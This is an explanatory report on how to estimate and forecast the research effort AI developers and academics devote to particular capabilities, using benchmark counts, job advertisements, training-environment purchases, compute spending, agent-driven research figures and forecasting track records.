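The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to the work that went into it, because writing one professional task by hand can take an expert longer than generating thousands of tasks by computer. Three of the 43 benchmarks contain 68% of all the tasks. One of them, a simulated online shop called WebShop, has 12,251 tasks, or 17% of the total. WebShop's tasks are so alike that about 14 of them, on average, cover roughly nine-tenths of the job fields and skills found in a sample of 300. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped sampling from a benchmark once new tasks added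 little variety, which reduced WebShop's share to 3%. GDPval, a set of 220 tasks from professional work, covers more fields and skills than any of the large benchmarks.

Small categories are also sensitive to the work of a single team. The percentages refer to 19,179 examples, more than the number of sampled tasks, presumably because a task that belongs to several fields counts once in each. Legal work's 0.3% is therefore about 60 examples. If one team released a legal benchmark that added 300 more, the share would rise sixfold to 1.8%, though perhaps only ten people had done extra work. A forecaster should report how many separate teams have built benchmarks for a capability, along with the number of tasks.

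The data on physical work are weaker still, because only two of the benchmarks cover it. Wang and colleagues found that many robotics tests cover single movements, such as grasping or pushing, that aren't a whole task in any job. Others show the robot a picture of the goal instead of describing it in words, so the language model had no description to classify. A low share for plumbing or nursing in this count is therefore weak evidence of how many people are working on robots for those jobs.

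### Gaps within well-covered fields

A benchmark can belong to the right field and still omit what makes the work hard. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task's technical difficulty from its organisational difficulty, which arises when other people hold the information, authority or materials the task requires. In the paper's example, an employee must establish colleagues' dates of service after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the answer may depend on a staff handbook, the merger agreement and an outside consultant, which may contradict one another.

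Barres and colleagues examined 997 benchmarks in two groups. The first group has 522 benchmarks they class as prominent because they appear in two public indices, were introduced in papers that leading conferences singled out, or have scores reported by at least two of five large AI companies. The second has 523 benchmarks from conference papers about organisational settings or games, and 48 benchmarks belong to both groups. The researchers used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check the paper or other description of each benchmark for six organisational conditions, and required a quotation to support every positive finding.

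| Condition built into the benchmark | Prominent benchmarks | Organisational and game-based benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| The task depends on other activities | 4% | 32% |
| Information is scattered, contradictory or unwritten | 13% | 52% |
| Someone else has the right to decide or approve | 5% | 16% |
| Timing and order matter | 7% | 34% |
| People have different interests | 8% | 37% |
| Circumstances change during the task | 9% | 34% |
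| At least one of these | 23% | 77% |

Many more benchmark designers know about these conditions than test for them. Of the prominent benchmarks, 60% have a paper that mentions at least one condition, 23% build one into the test, and 16% report a separate result for it. When a benchmark does include a condition, it tends to use a simple form. Of the 66 prominent benchmarks with difficult information, only 4 require the system to get knowledge from colleagues. In the most common form, found in 25 of them, the system has to reconcile contradictory sources in the material it is given.

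However, coverage is growing. Only 1 of the 49 prominent benchmarks published before 2023 included any of the six conditions, compared with 42 of the 129 published in 2026. Barres and colleagues attribute part of this rise to the public indices, which have recently favoured tests of agents.

The difference between the two columns is expected, because Barres and colleagues chose the second group for its likely organisational content. Still, it shows that researchers have built hundreds of tests of this kind that most of the field ignores. Counting existing benchmarks would therefore give a higher estimate of attention to organisational work than counting the benchmarks people use. Effort could also increase quickly if companies became interested, because the unused tests would already give them a way to measure success.

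The percentages call for some caution because the language model judged benchmarks by their descriptions rather than their tasks, and will have missed conditions not mentioned in a paper. In addition, two of the four authors work at Mercor, which sells training and evaluation data to AI companies and would benefit from demand for new benchmarks.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) present a Google DeepMind framework that divides human cognition into ten faculties that an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, should match. They think useful benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but see large gaps in the testing of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. This assessment is the judgement of specialists and is not based on a count of benchmarks.

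Tolan and colleagues also found very little work on metacognition and social interaction, in data that end in 2018. The agreement between two such different methods makes it more likely that these abilities have long been little studied. The two sources appear to disagree about attention and learning, which scored high in the earlier study. One reason is that Tolan and colleagues credited an ability with every benchmark that requires it, while Burnell and colleagues want tests that isolate it. Finding a face in a crowded photograph requires attention, but a system may score better on that test only because its vision has improved. The category "learning and abstraction" has the same weakness, because a system can learn to recognise cats during training and then learn nothing more once people are using it. For a capability such as learning after deployment, a forecaster should therefore count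 only benchmarks that a system would fail without that capability.

### How benchmark counts mislead

Developers build more benchmarks for tasks that a computer can score, so benchmark counts exaggerate how unevenly researchers divide their effort. Suppose two capabilities each get 100 papers a year. For the first, a program can check the answers, and 80 of the papers report a benchmark score. For the second, experts have to read the results, and only 20 of the papers report one. The first capability appears to get four times as much attention, although the effort is equal. Comparing a capability with its own past avoids most of this error, as long as the scoring method stays the same.

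The number of papers using a benchmark can fall while effort on the capability rises, because researchers move to a harder test once systems have nearly reached the maximum score. CIFAR-100 followed the image recognition test CIFAR-10 in this way, and SuperGLUE followed the language test GLUE. If papers using an old benchmark drop from 400 to 100 a year while papers using its successor rise from zero to 500, work on the capability has grown by half, but a forecaster who follows only the old benchmark will report a 75% drop. Forecasters can avoid this error by listing each benchmark's successors and counting the papers that use any of them, with each paper counted once.

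Some easy benchmarks remain popular for reasons other than research on the task they test. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, averaged about 7% of the hits in Tolan and colleagues' data between 2008 and 2018, and its share rose over the period. The much harder ImageNet averaged about 3%. Many people use MNIST to teach beginners or to check quickly that a new method runs, so these mentions are not evidence of much work on reading digits.

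Ambiguous benchmark names can also inflate the counts. The game of Go averaged about 17% of the hits, with no upward trend, even though its major breakthrough came only in 2016. Some of those hits may simply be the common verb "go". UCI, a widely used collection of datasets that averaged about 9%, shares its name with a university. As with any keyword search, a forecaster can read a sample of the hits to estimate what share of them actually refer to the benchmark.

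A benchmark score is weaker evidence of research effort now than when these data were collected. Most of the 328 benchmarks tested one narrow task, and researchers usually found it easiest to build a specialised system for it, so a reported score was good evidence of work on that task. Developers now run one general model on dozens of benchmarks and publish all the scores together. Barres and colleagues found 166 benchmarks that at least two of five large companies had reported in the documents accompanying their main models. Running a finished model on one more test takes little work, and the score may improve because of general progress, without anyone having worked on the ability being tested. As with the topic counts, a forecaster should therefore leave out papers that only report a score.

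Researchers may also put real effort into a capability without using a shared benchmark. Those working on contract drafting, for example, may ask lawyers to judge the results, so their papers name no benchmark. Comparing the number of papers on the topic with the number that use a shared benchmark can reveal this. If a topic search finds 640 papers that advance contract drafting and only 50 of them use a shared benchmark, many researchers are working on the problem but the field has no accepted test. If both numbers are close to zero, neglect is the likelier explanation, but a company may still be training models on thousands of private contract tasks. Barres and colleagues had to leave out companies' internal tests that have no public description, and counts of papers miss that work too.

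## Estimating what AI companies work on internally

Much of the work that improves the leading AI models never appears in a paper. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from post-training (everything a developer does to a model after the initial training on general text), and mainly from more reinforcement learning. That work is largely making tasks, writing scoring procedures and running experiments, and companies publish little about it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a similar problem with the automation of AI research, where nearly all the evidence comes from patchy, voluntary company releases.

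Companies still leave evidence of their priorities, because they have to hire people, buy data and advertise their products. Each kind of evidence gives only a rough estimate of the share of effort a company devotes to a capability, and each has different sources of error.

### Job advertisements and acquisitions

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) counted the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of the roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. OpenAI had 21 roles for designing its own chips, or 3% of its list, which implies about 700 roles in all. Its seven robotics roles were 1% of that total, but 14% of its research roles if all seven count as research. The best denominator is the number of roles that involve building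 or improving AI systems, which is somewhere between the number of research roles and the total.

Advertisements measure how fast a team is growing, not how big it is. Let $s$ be a team's share of the staff, $g_t$ the team's yearly growth rate and $g$ the company's. If we ignore replacements for people who leave, the team's share of advertisements is

$$a = s\,\frac{g_t}{g}$$

so the forecaster can estimate $s$ as $a g / g_t$. If a team has 2% of the advertisements and doubles in a year while the company grows by 50%, it has about 1% of the staff. In practice the forecaster has to guess $g_t$. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, 20 open roles could belong to a large team or to one that doesn't exist yet, and a single advertisement may lead to ten hires or none.

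Recruitment takes months, so a job advertisement usually appears before the work begins and is one of the few signs of what a company will work on next. But companies know that rivals read their advertisements, and they can hide a project behind a title such as "Research Engineer". Some advertisements also reveal a method but not the capability it is meant to produce. Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds reinforcement learning environments and for another that builds very realistic settings for long tasks, but did not state in either description which abilities come first. Differences between companies can also be misleading. xAI had 27 roles for producing human data, while the other three companies had no dedicated labelling roles, probably because they buy such work from outside. Epoch AI has since analysed more than 1,600 advertisements from six Chinese companies in the same way.

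An acquisition can add a whole team at once. A forecaster can measure the increase by dividing the number of researchers who move by the size of the buyer's technical staff. The purchase price is a poor measure, since the buyer may also be paying for customers or to keep the team away from a rival. Companies announce acquisitions and new teams at about the time the work starts, but the announcement describes the project the company wants people to hear about, and the staff may soon move to something else.

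### Training environments and expert-written data

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that sell them reinforcement learning environments. Programming and mathematics environments came first and are still the most common. Demand is now growing for environments that cover office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making spreadsheets, while one interviewee thought demand for mathematics environments might be shrinking. Because companies train models on the environments they buy, demand is fairly direct evidence of what they are working on.

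Total spending on environments is uncertain. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic buys only tens of millions of dollars' worth a year from suppliers of programming and computer-use environments. Anthropic may never have spent the $1 billion it discussed, so forecasters shouldn't treat that as an established figure.

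Prices are better known. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though rare ones cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

The simplest measure is the share of spending on environments that goes to one capability, but it needs correcting for exclusivity and in-house work. Exclusive use of an environment costs four to five times as much, so high spending may reflect secrecy more than quantity. Purchases also omit the environments that companies build themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that companies had recently moved much more of this work in-house. Companies do this partly to keep their training priorities confidential, so purchases may provide the least evidence about the projects they care about most.

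The purchase price is also only part of the cost. Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 of computing power on each task during training. A thousand contract-drafting tasks at $1,000 each would then cost $1 million to buy and $2.4 million to use. Mechanize has an interest in making tasks look cheap compared with computing power, but the purchase price is only part of the cost across the industry as a whole. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on computing power for research and development (R&D) at about $19 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure.

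A company has to obtain environments before it can train on them, so purchases come some months before the improved model. But the public learns about these purchases irregularly, and mostly from sellers who benefit if the market looks busy. If nobody sells environments for a capability, the most likely explanation is that few companies are training for it.

### How companies divide their computing power

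The final training run produces the model that a company releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of these runs with total R&D spending on computing power at three companies. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, the R&D spending figures come from stock market filings.

| Company and period | Computing power for R&D | Share spent on final training runs |
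|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, models that the companies never released and other research. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is about 12%. The percentages are shares of spending, not computation, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

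Outsiders can often estimate the cost of a final training run from what is known about the model, but they can't divide it among capabilities, because one run improves many abilities at once. Companies try out new abilities in experiments, so outsiders can't see most of the spending that would reveal a company's priorities. A company could spend millions of dollars on a capability over a year without affecting any released model.

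Companies also use computing power to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, after a higher R&D share in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or 27%. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. Spending rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

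Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a forecaster can project its total computing power from contracts it has already signed. It is harder to predict how Anthropic will divide that total, because the prospectus says all kinds of work share the same computing power, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split. It could presumably move a large amount to a new project much faster than it could hire a team of matching size.

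### Reported benchmarks and public statements

The documents that accompany a new model list its scores on the benchmarks the company wants customers to judge it by. A forecaster can calculate the share of these benchmarks that test a given capability. Because running an extra test takes little effort, changes in this share between successive models are more informative than the share itself. If a company reported one legal test last year and reports six now, it has probably begun to care about legal work.

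These scores describe past effort. Denain and Wu match R&D spending to models released one quarter later, so a score published in June reflects work done in the spring or earlier. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect companies to publish strong results to help with marketing and recruitment, and warn that they may leave out weak ones. A missing score can therefore mean that a company has not worked on the capability, or that it has worked hard and failed.

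Company leaders usually rank their priorities without giving amounts. Sam Altman, for example, said that OpenAI had put reasoning, coding and engineering first, but he said so only after the work was done. A prospectus describes future plans, and a company risks legal action if it misleads investors. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its AI systems would improve their own successors. The company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The prospectus may exaggerate how central the plan is because it is written for investors, but it would be surprising if Anthropic spent only 1% of its effort on it. Statements like these are most useful for ruling out extreme shares of effort.

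Anthropic has published one actual share, for safety work, which received about 6% of the company's R&D computing power in a sample week in July 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Raj's *AI is now building AI* notes the company's caution that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing as much computing power as training a leading model. Safety work's share of staff could therefore be well above 6%. The same is probably true of any capability that people study mainly by reading a model's output.

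### Metrics that companies could report

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is automating AI research, how this affects progress and whether people can still oversee the work. A few could be adapted to measure attention to a capability, though none was designed for that.

Researcher time allocation is the most promising measure. Software, possibly an AI system, would classify what is on a researcher's screen as writing code, designing experiments, reviewing AI output and so on. The company would then report the mean and median percentage of time spent on each activity. Chan and colleagues consider this moderately feasible, but note that employees' privacy is one obstacle and that the software would miss thinking done away from the screen. The activity categories also don't show which capability the work is for, since someone debugging code could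 be working on robots or on contracts. If the company added a project label to each entry, the result would approximate an attention share measured in working time.

The capital share of research spending is the percentage that goes to computing power:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{computing costs for R\&D}}{\text{all R\&D spending, including staff}} \times 100$$

The share of an AI company's research spending that goes to computing power should rise as AI systems take over work from people, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive or the company ran larger training runs. The share doesn't show which capability the money was for, but it does show how much of the company's effort a staff count leaves out. No exact figure for a leading company is public. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives $7.33 billion for computing power and infrastructure out of $12.65 billion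 in operating expenses in 2025, or 58%, but this includes the cost of serving customers.

Two other proposed metrics are the number of researchers in each team and the distribution of computing power. Where a team works on a single capability, its size would show how much effort goes into that capability. The proposal divides computing power by stage, such as initial training, post-training and experiments, and suggests software to label each job on the company's machines. This software could presumably label jobs by capability too.

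Companies hold nearly all of this information, and Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of computing power as highly sensitive. They suggest that governments collect it confidentially, along with the capital share, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Totals would hide each company's plans but still suit a forecaster, because the arrival date depends on the whole industry's effort. Outside organisations can already estimate staff numbers from sources such as LinkedIn. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These evaluators could probably see which projects receive resources, but a forecaster would learn only what they were free to publish.

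### When AI agents do the research

A researcher-year measures effort well as long as people do the research. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to thezvi, the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, many of whom don't do research. Anthropic also said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

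Anthropic produced these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and no outsider has confirmed them. Anthropic is selling both Claude and its own shares, so it benefits from appearing far ahead in automation. But the figures also make regulation more likely, which gives it a reason not to appear too far ahead.

Thirty thousand agents are not equivalent to 30,000 researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people's review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, because Claude writes so much of it. A better approach is to ask how much human work the staff would have needed without AI. Let $H$ be the researcher-years that people actually spend. Suppose that a task takes a fraction $c$ of the usual human time when Claude collaborates and a fraction $d$ when it leads. If Anthropic's percentages refer to the time the work would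 take people unaided, the equivalent effort is

$$W = \frac{H}{0.10 + 0.64c + 0.26d}$$

With $c = 0.5$ and $d = 0.2$, $W$ is about $2.1H$, so a head count misses more than half of the effort. With the more cautious values $c = 0.9$ and $d = 0.5$, $W$ is only about $1.2H$. Surveying staff to find the true values may not help much. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of an Anthropic risk report by the AI testing organisation METR, cites research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

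The correction also differs between topics. At Anthropic, safety work received about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research, double its share of all R&D computing power. Agents probably add less to research on a capability such as contract drafting, where a lawyer has to check the results, than to research on one that a program can score.

Agents also let a company change direction faster. Putting 50 more people on a problem means months of hiring or taking them away from other projects, but a company can start 1,500 agents on it within days if it has the computing power, suitable tasks and enough people to check the output. Such a move wouldn't show up in job advertisements, so forecasters need to check the other traces more often than they would have a few years ago.

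### Combining three weak traces

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 technical staff and spends $5 billion a year on computing power for R&D, as OpenAI did in 2024. A forecaster wants to know how much of this effort goes to making AI better at drafting contracts, and has found three pieces of evidence. Apart from OpenAI's spending, the numbers are invented.

| Trace | Raw share | Correction | Estimate | Uncertainty factor |
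|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | 4 of 200 technical roles, or 2% | Team probably grows twice as fast as the company | 1% | 4 |
| Environment purchases | $2 million of $250 million, or 0.8% | Company builds as much again in-house, none of it legal | 0.4% | 4 |
| Reported benchmarks | 1 of 50, or 2% | Company probably chose a flattering test | 1% | 10 |

An uncertainty factor of 4 means that the true share could plausibly be four times higher or lower. Because the errors multiply, the forecaster averages the logarithms of the estimates $s_i$ and gives less weight to those with a larger factor $k_i$:

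$$\ln \hat{s} = \sum_i w_i \ln s_i, \qquad w_i \propto \frac{1}{(\ln k_i)^2}$$

Advertisements and purchases each get a weight of about 42%, and benchmarks get 15%. The combined share is about 0.7%. The combined uncertainty factor would be about 2.5 if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because a company that wants to hide a project will hide all three traces of it. Keeping a factor of 4 is therefore safer, and gives a range of roughly 0.2% to 2.7%.

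If the share is the same for staff and computing power, about seven people work on contract drafting, with a plausible range of 2 to 27. At an assumed $1 million per employee, the company's R&D budget is $6 billion. Contract drafting gets about $40 million of that, with a plausible range of $10 million to $160 million. This amount already includes the agents, because the company pays for them as computing power, so multiplying it to allow for automation would count them twice.

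The published papers on contract drafting represented about 1,600 researcher-years, on the central guess of one researcher-year per paper. Five companies like this one would add only 35 people, or 2%. But if each researcher-year behind those papers cost $150,000, the public research cost $240 million, and the roughly $200 million that the five companies spend together would nearly double the total. A forecaster who adds company work to public research should therefore measure both in money.

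## Forecasting where attention will go next

Once the forecaster has an estimate of present effort, the next step is to project it over the coming years. The simplest method is to extend the recent trend. If a topic has $R_0$ papers this year and grows at a yearly rate $g$, then after $t$ years it will have

$$R_t = R_0(1+g)^t$$

papers a year. For contract drafting, 1,600 papers and 25% growth lead to about 4,900 papers in the fifth year. If the whole field keeps growing at 6.3%, the topic's share rises from 0.6% to 1.4%.

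Extrapolating a capability's share of papers instead of its paper count requires a forecast of the whole field's growth, which is also uncertain. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, found that the number of AI papers posted to arXiv each month doubles about every 23 months, which is growth of 44% a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply the field by 37, while ten years at 6.3% would not quite double it. The two rates come from different years and collections of papers, but a forecaster could defend using either.

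Extending a trend works for a year or two and then becomes unreliable, especially for a topic that has recently taken off. For example, AI safety's share of conference papers grew by about 61% a year from 2019 to 2026. At that rate, every accepted paper would be about safety within six more years. An S-shaped curve fitted to the 2019 and 2026 shares stays below 100% but reaches 63% in 2032, which is hardly more believable.

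A better approach is to let the topic's growth fade towards that of the field:

$$g_t = g_F + (g_0 - g_F)\,d^{\,t}$$

Here $g_0$ is the topic's present growth, $g_F$ is the field's, and $d$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the difference that remains after each year. With $d = 0.7$, growth in contract drafting falls from 25% to about 9% by the fifth year, and the yearly count reaches 3,000 instead of 4,900. The forecaster can estimate $d$ from older topics that once grew as fast.

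### How well people have forecast paper counts

Several public forecasts of paper counts have been checked against the outcome. Metaculus (2020), a website that combines many people's forecasts, asked how many papers on few-shot learning (learning a task from only a few examples) would appear on arXiv in the six months from 14 December 2020. The combined forecast of 74 people was 749, and the count was 744.

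Forecasts for a full year were less accurate. For the year from 14 January 2021, Metaculus (2021) gave a median forecast of 1,787 few-shot papers, with the middle half of the probability between 1,579 and 1,978. The result was 1,671, so the median was 7% too high, but the result was within that range. Metaculus (2021) also forecast 4,031 reinforcement learning papers for the same year, 19% more than the actual 3,375.

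These tests were fairly easy. All three questions stayed open for about two months after counting began, so by the end forecasters could look up a third of the six-month total, or a sixth of the yearly ones. Both topics were also large and well known. A neglected capability with 30 papers a year would be harder to forecast, because one workshop could double the count.

The long-range questions had ranges that turned out too narrow. One from Metaculus (2020) is about the number of few-shot papers from the start of 2020 to the end of 2026. The last estimate before it closed in February 2025 was "more than 20,000", the top of the permitted range. A similar question from Metaculus (2020), on reinforcement learning papers from December 2020 to the end of 2030, closed at "more than 50,000".

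The totals could pass either limit without extraordinary growth. If reinforcement learning papers had stayed at 3,375 a year, ten years of them would come to about 34,000, and growth of less than 9% a year would take the total past 50,000. Few-shot papers needed growth of about 25% a year to pass 20,000. Whoever set the limits seems to have underestimated how modest growth compounds, so we can't tell from the final estimates whether forecasters expected 21,000 few-shot papers or 60,000. By February 2025, forecasters could also see five of the seven years, so their estimate was partly based on papers already published. Someone writing a long-range forecast should leave the top of the range open and work in multiples, such as two or five times today's output.

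### More benchmark progress than papers suggested

The short Metaculus questions belonged to a larger set that the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each question, he checked where the true value fell within the forecasters' predicted range of outcomes. He found no bias overall, but forecasters had overestimated the number of papers and the growth of computing power, and underestimated progress on benchmarks.

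The forecasts also missed by a lot when they were too optimistic, with the true value more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median. Forecasts made long before the answer was known were no worse than those made shortly before, although most questions covered only a couple of years.

Prieto cautions that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results, and that counts of new papers over six months may depend more on conference dates than on growth. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which brought many people into the field. He also cites a 2021 analysis that found weak signs that forecasters overestimated the pace of progress, the opposite of his result for benchmarks.

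More recent forecasts only partly fit the pattern. Epoch AI examined a survey in which 421 people predicted AI developments during 2025. Their median forecast was nearly exact for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%), too low for the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% against 82%), and too high for the programming test SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%). Most respondents expected rapid progress, which may be why they did not underestimate benchmarks more consistently. The survey had no questions about papers, so the evidence that people overestimate publication counts still comes from the older data.

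If Prieto's pattern is real, it is risky to predict capability by assuming a fixed gain per paper. Suppose a forecaster expects 1,000 papers on a topic to raise a benchmark score by 10 points, but researchers publish only 800 and the score rises by 12. Progress per paper is then 50% higher than expected, perhaps because companies did unpublished work or because general models improved. A forecaster who saw only the low paper count would have moved the capability's predicted arrival date later instead of earlier.

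### Machine forecasts of research topics

Researchers have also trained software to predict what other researchers will study. Krenn and colleagues built a network of 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 arXiv papers, joining two concepts whenever a paper mentioned both. They then ranked the pairs that no paper had yet joined by how likely a paper was to join them one, three or five years later. This kind of task is called link prediction.

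Each system was scored on the chance that it ranks a pair of concepts that later became joined above a pair that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The best systems reached 0.93 for pairs joined by at least one later paper and more than 0.995 for pairs joined by at least three. Systems that used hand-picked features of the network, such as how many neighbours a concept has, did better than those that learned their own features. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) applied a similar method to the harder question of which new pairs would have a high impact, and reached 0.948.

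The predictions are less useful in practice than the scores suggest, because only 1% to 3% of the pairs became joined. A system scoring 0.93 could pick out two-thirds of the pairs that later became joined while wrongly picking 5% of the rest. If 2% of all pairs become joined, nearly four-fifths of its picks are wrong. Link prediction also doesn't estimate how many people will work on a pair. A forecaster could learn from it that someone will probably soon apply a popular training method to contracts, but not whether to expect three papers or three hundred.

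A more direct test asks how much a topic's share will change. Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PRESCIENCE*, sorted about 98,000 AI papers into 202 topics. From the papers of October 2023 to September 2024 and their authors' earlier records, the task was to predict how each topic's share would change in the following twelve months. They tried only simple methods:

| Basis of the prediction | $R^2$ | Correlation |
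|---|---|---|
| Trend in monthly paper counts | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Authors' standing, measured by h-index | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Number of papers the authors had published before | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| Citations to the topic's recent papers | −2.37 | 0.61 |

The h-index measures how many well-cited papers a researcher has. The correlation shows whether a method puts the topics in roughly the right order, from losing share to gaining it. $R^2$ also accounts for the size of the changes. An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the true average change for every topic. An $R^2$ of 0.15 means that extending the trend reduces the typical error by only about 8%.

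Citations were the best predictor of how topics would rank by change in attention, but the worst predictor of how large each change would be. Rescaling the citation forecasts perfectly would raise their $R^2$ to 0.37, the square of the correlation. But Ajith and colleagues had already set the scale from earlier data, and that scale did not fit the next year. A forecaster can therefore use citations to judge which topics are likely to gain attention, but should predict a smaller change than they seem to imply. More elaborate methods may do better, especially with data on conferences, grants and institutions, which this dataset leaves out.

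Language models can make written predictions about future research. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 52 topics, with twelve starting dates for each, for a total of 624 trials. In each trial, a model read the recent literature on one topic and proposed five research ideas, and a second model judged whether papers from roughly the next four months matched them. The baseline gave the forecasting model up to 20 recent abstracts, while the best alternative gave it a one-paragraph summary of up to 60 papers.

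| Model | Trials with a match, from abstracts | Trials with a match, from a summary | Summary ideas that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 95% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62% | 95% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% | 53% | 17% |

The two Qwen2.5 models, which are small and fairly old, lead partly because their ideas are vague, though Li and colleagues could not determine how much of the lead this explains. Across the models they checked for this, the most specific ideas matched a paper about 21% of the time, and the broadest 41%. The judging may also be unreliable, since human annotators in an earlier version of the study agreed only slightly more often than chance. And the models may have seen some of the later papers during training. For now, such forecasts are useful for listing possible directions for a person to check, but not for estimating how much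 effort each direction will get.

### What makes attention move suddenly

All these methods rely on past data, so they do badly when a field changes direction. Such changes usually have a trigger, and four triggers are common enough to watch for.

A striking result persuades researchers that a problem can now be solved. Few-shot learning is a likely example. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 performed many tasks when given a few examples in its prompt, and the number of few-shot papers then grew beyond the question's range. Part of that growth may be keyword drift, since "few-shot" also became the usual term for putting examples in a prompt.

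A new benchmark or prize gives people a target and a way to prove they have reached it. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has often put SWE-bench Verified first when announcing a model, and that some people's job is to raise scores on it. Many respondents to the 2025 survey expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because skill at cyberattacks would attract scrutiny. Scores rose well past their forecast, so fear of scrutiny may deter companies less than the respondents expected.

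Customer demand can grow faster than even optimists expect. According to Epoch AI, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion a year later, almost twice the median forecast. Demand for a single capability depends on whether customers would pay for it separately or would buy the same product without it. Few people would choose a chatbot for its sense of humour, but law firms might pay a lot for one that drafts reliable contracts.

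The fourth trigger is a rival approach that has stalled, which leaves its researchers looking for something else to work on. In the network of Krenn and colleagues, the concept with the most connections was "logic program" from 2000, "neural network" from 2005, "experimental result" from 2011, "machine learning" from 2013 and "neural network" again from 2015. That sequence is consistent with researchers leaving approaches that had stopped producing results, but it doesn't establish why they left. The record is also noisy, since "experimental result" isn't a research approach.

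A list of triggers makes shifts in attention look more likely than they are, because people remember the topics that took off and forget the ones where a prize or a clever result changed nothing. Forecasters can correct for this by choosing a group of topics that looked similar some years ago, without regard to what happened next, and counting how many took off.

### What it costs to change direction

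Researchers find it difficult to switch to a subject that has become more attractive, and the best estimates of how difficult come from biomedicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses scientists' decisions about whether to apply for this money. Scientists whose earlier work was close to the subject gave up little by applying, while others would have had to change direction. By comparing how strongly distance from the subject discouraged scientists with how strongly money attracted them, Myers estimated how much money it takes to get them to change direction.

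Myers's own summary of the work, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), puts the price of a 30% change in what a scientist studies at roughly $4 million in expected funding, far more than the NIH awards through any of its common grants. A scientist's distance from the subject also mattered much more than money. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the subject had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

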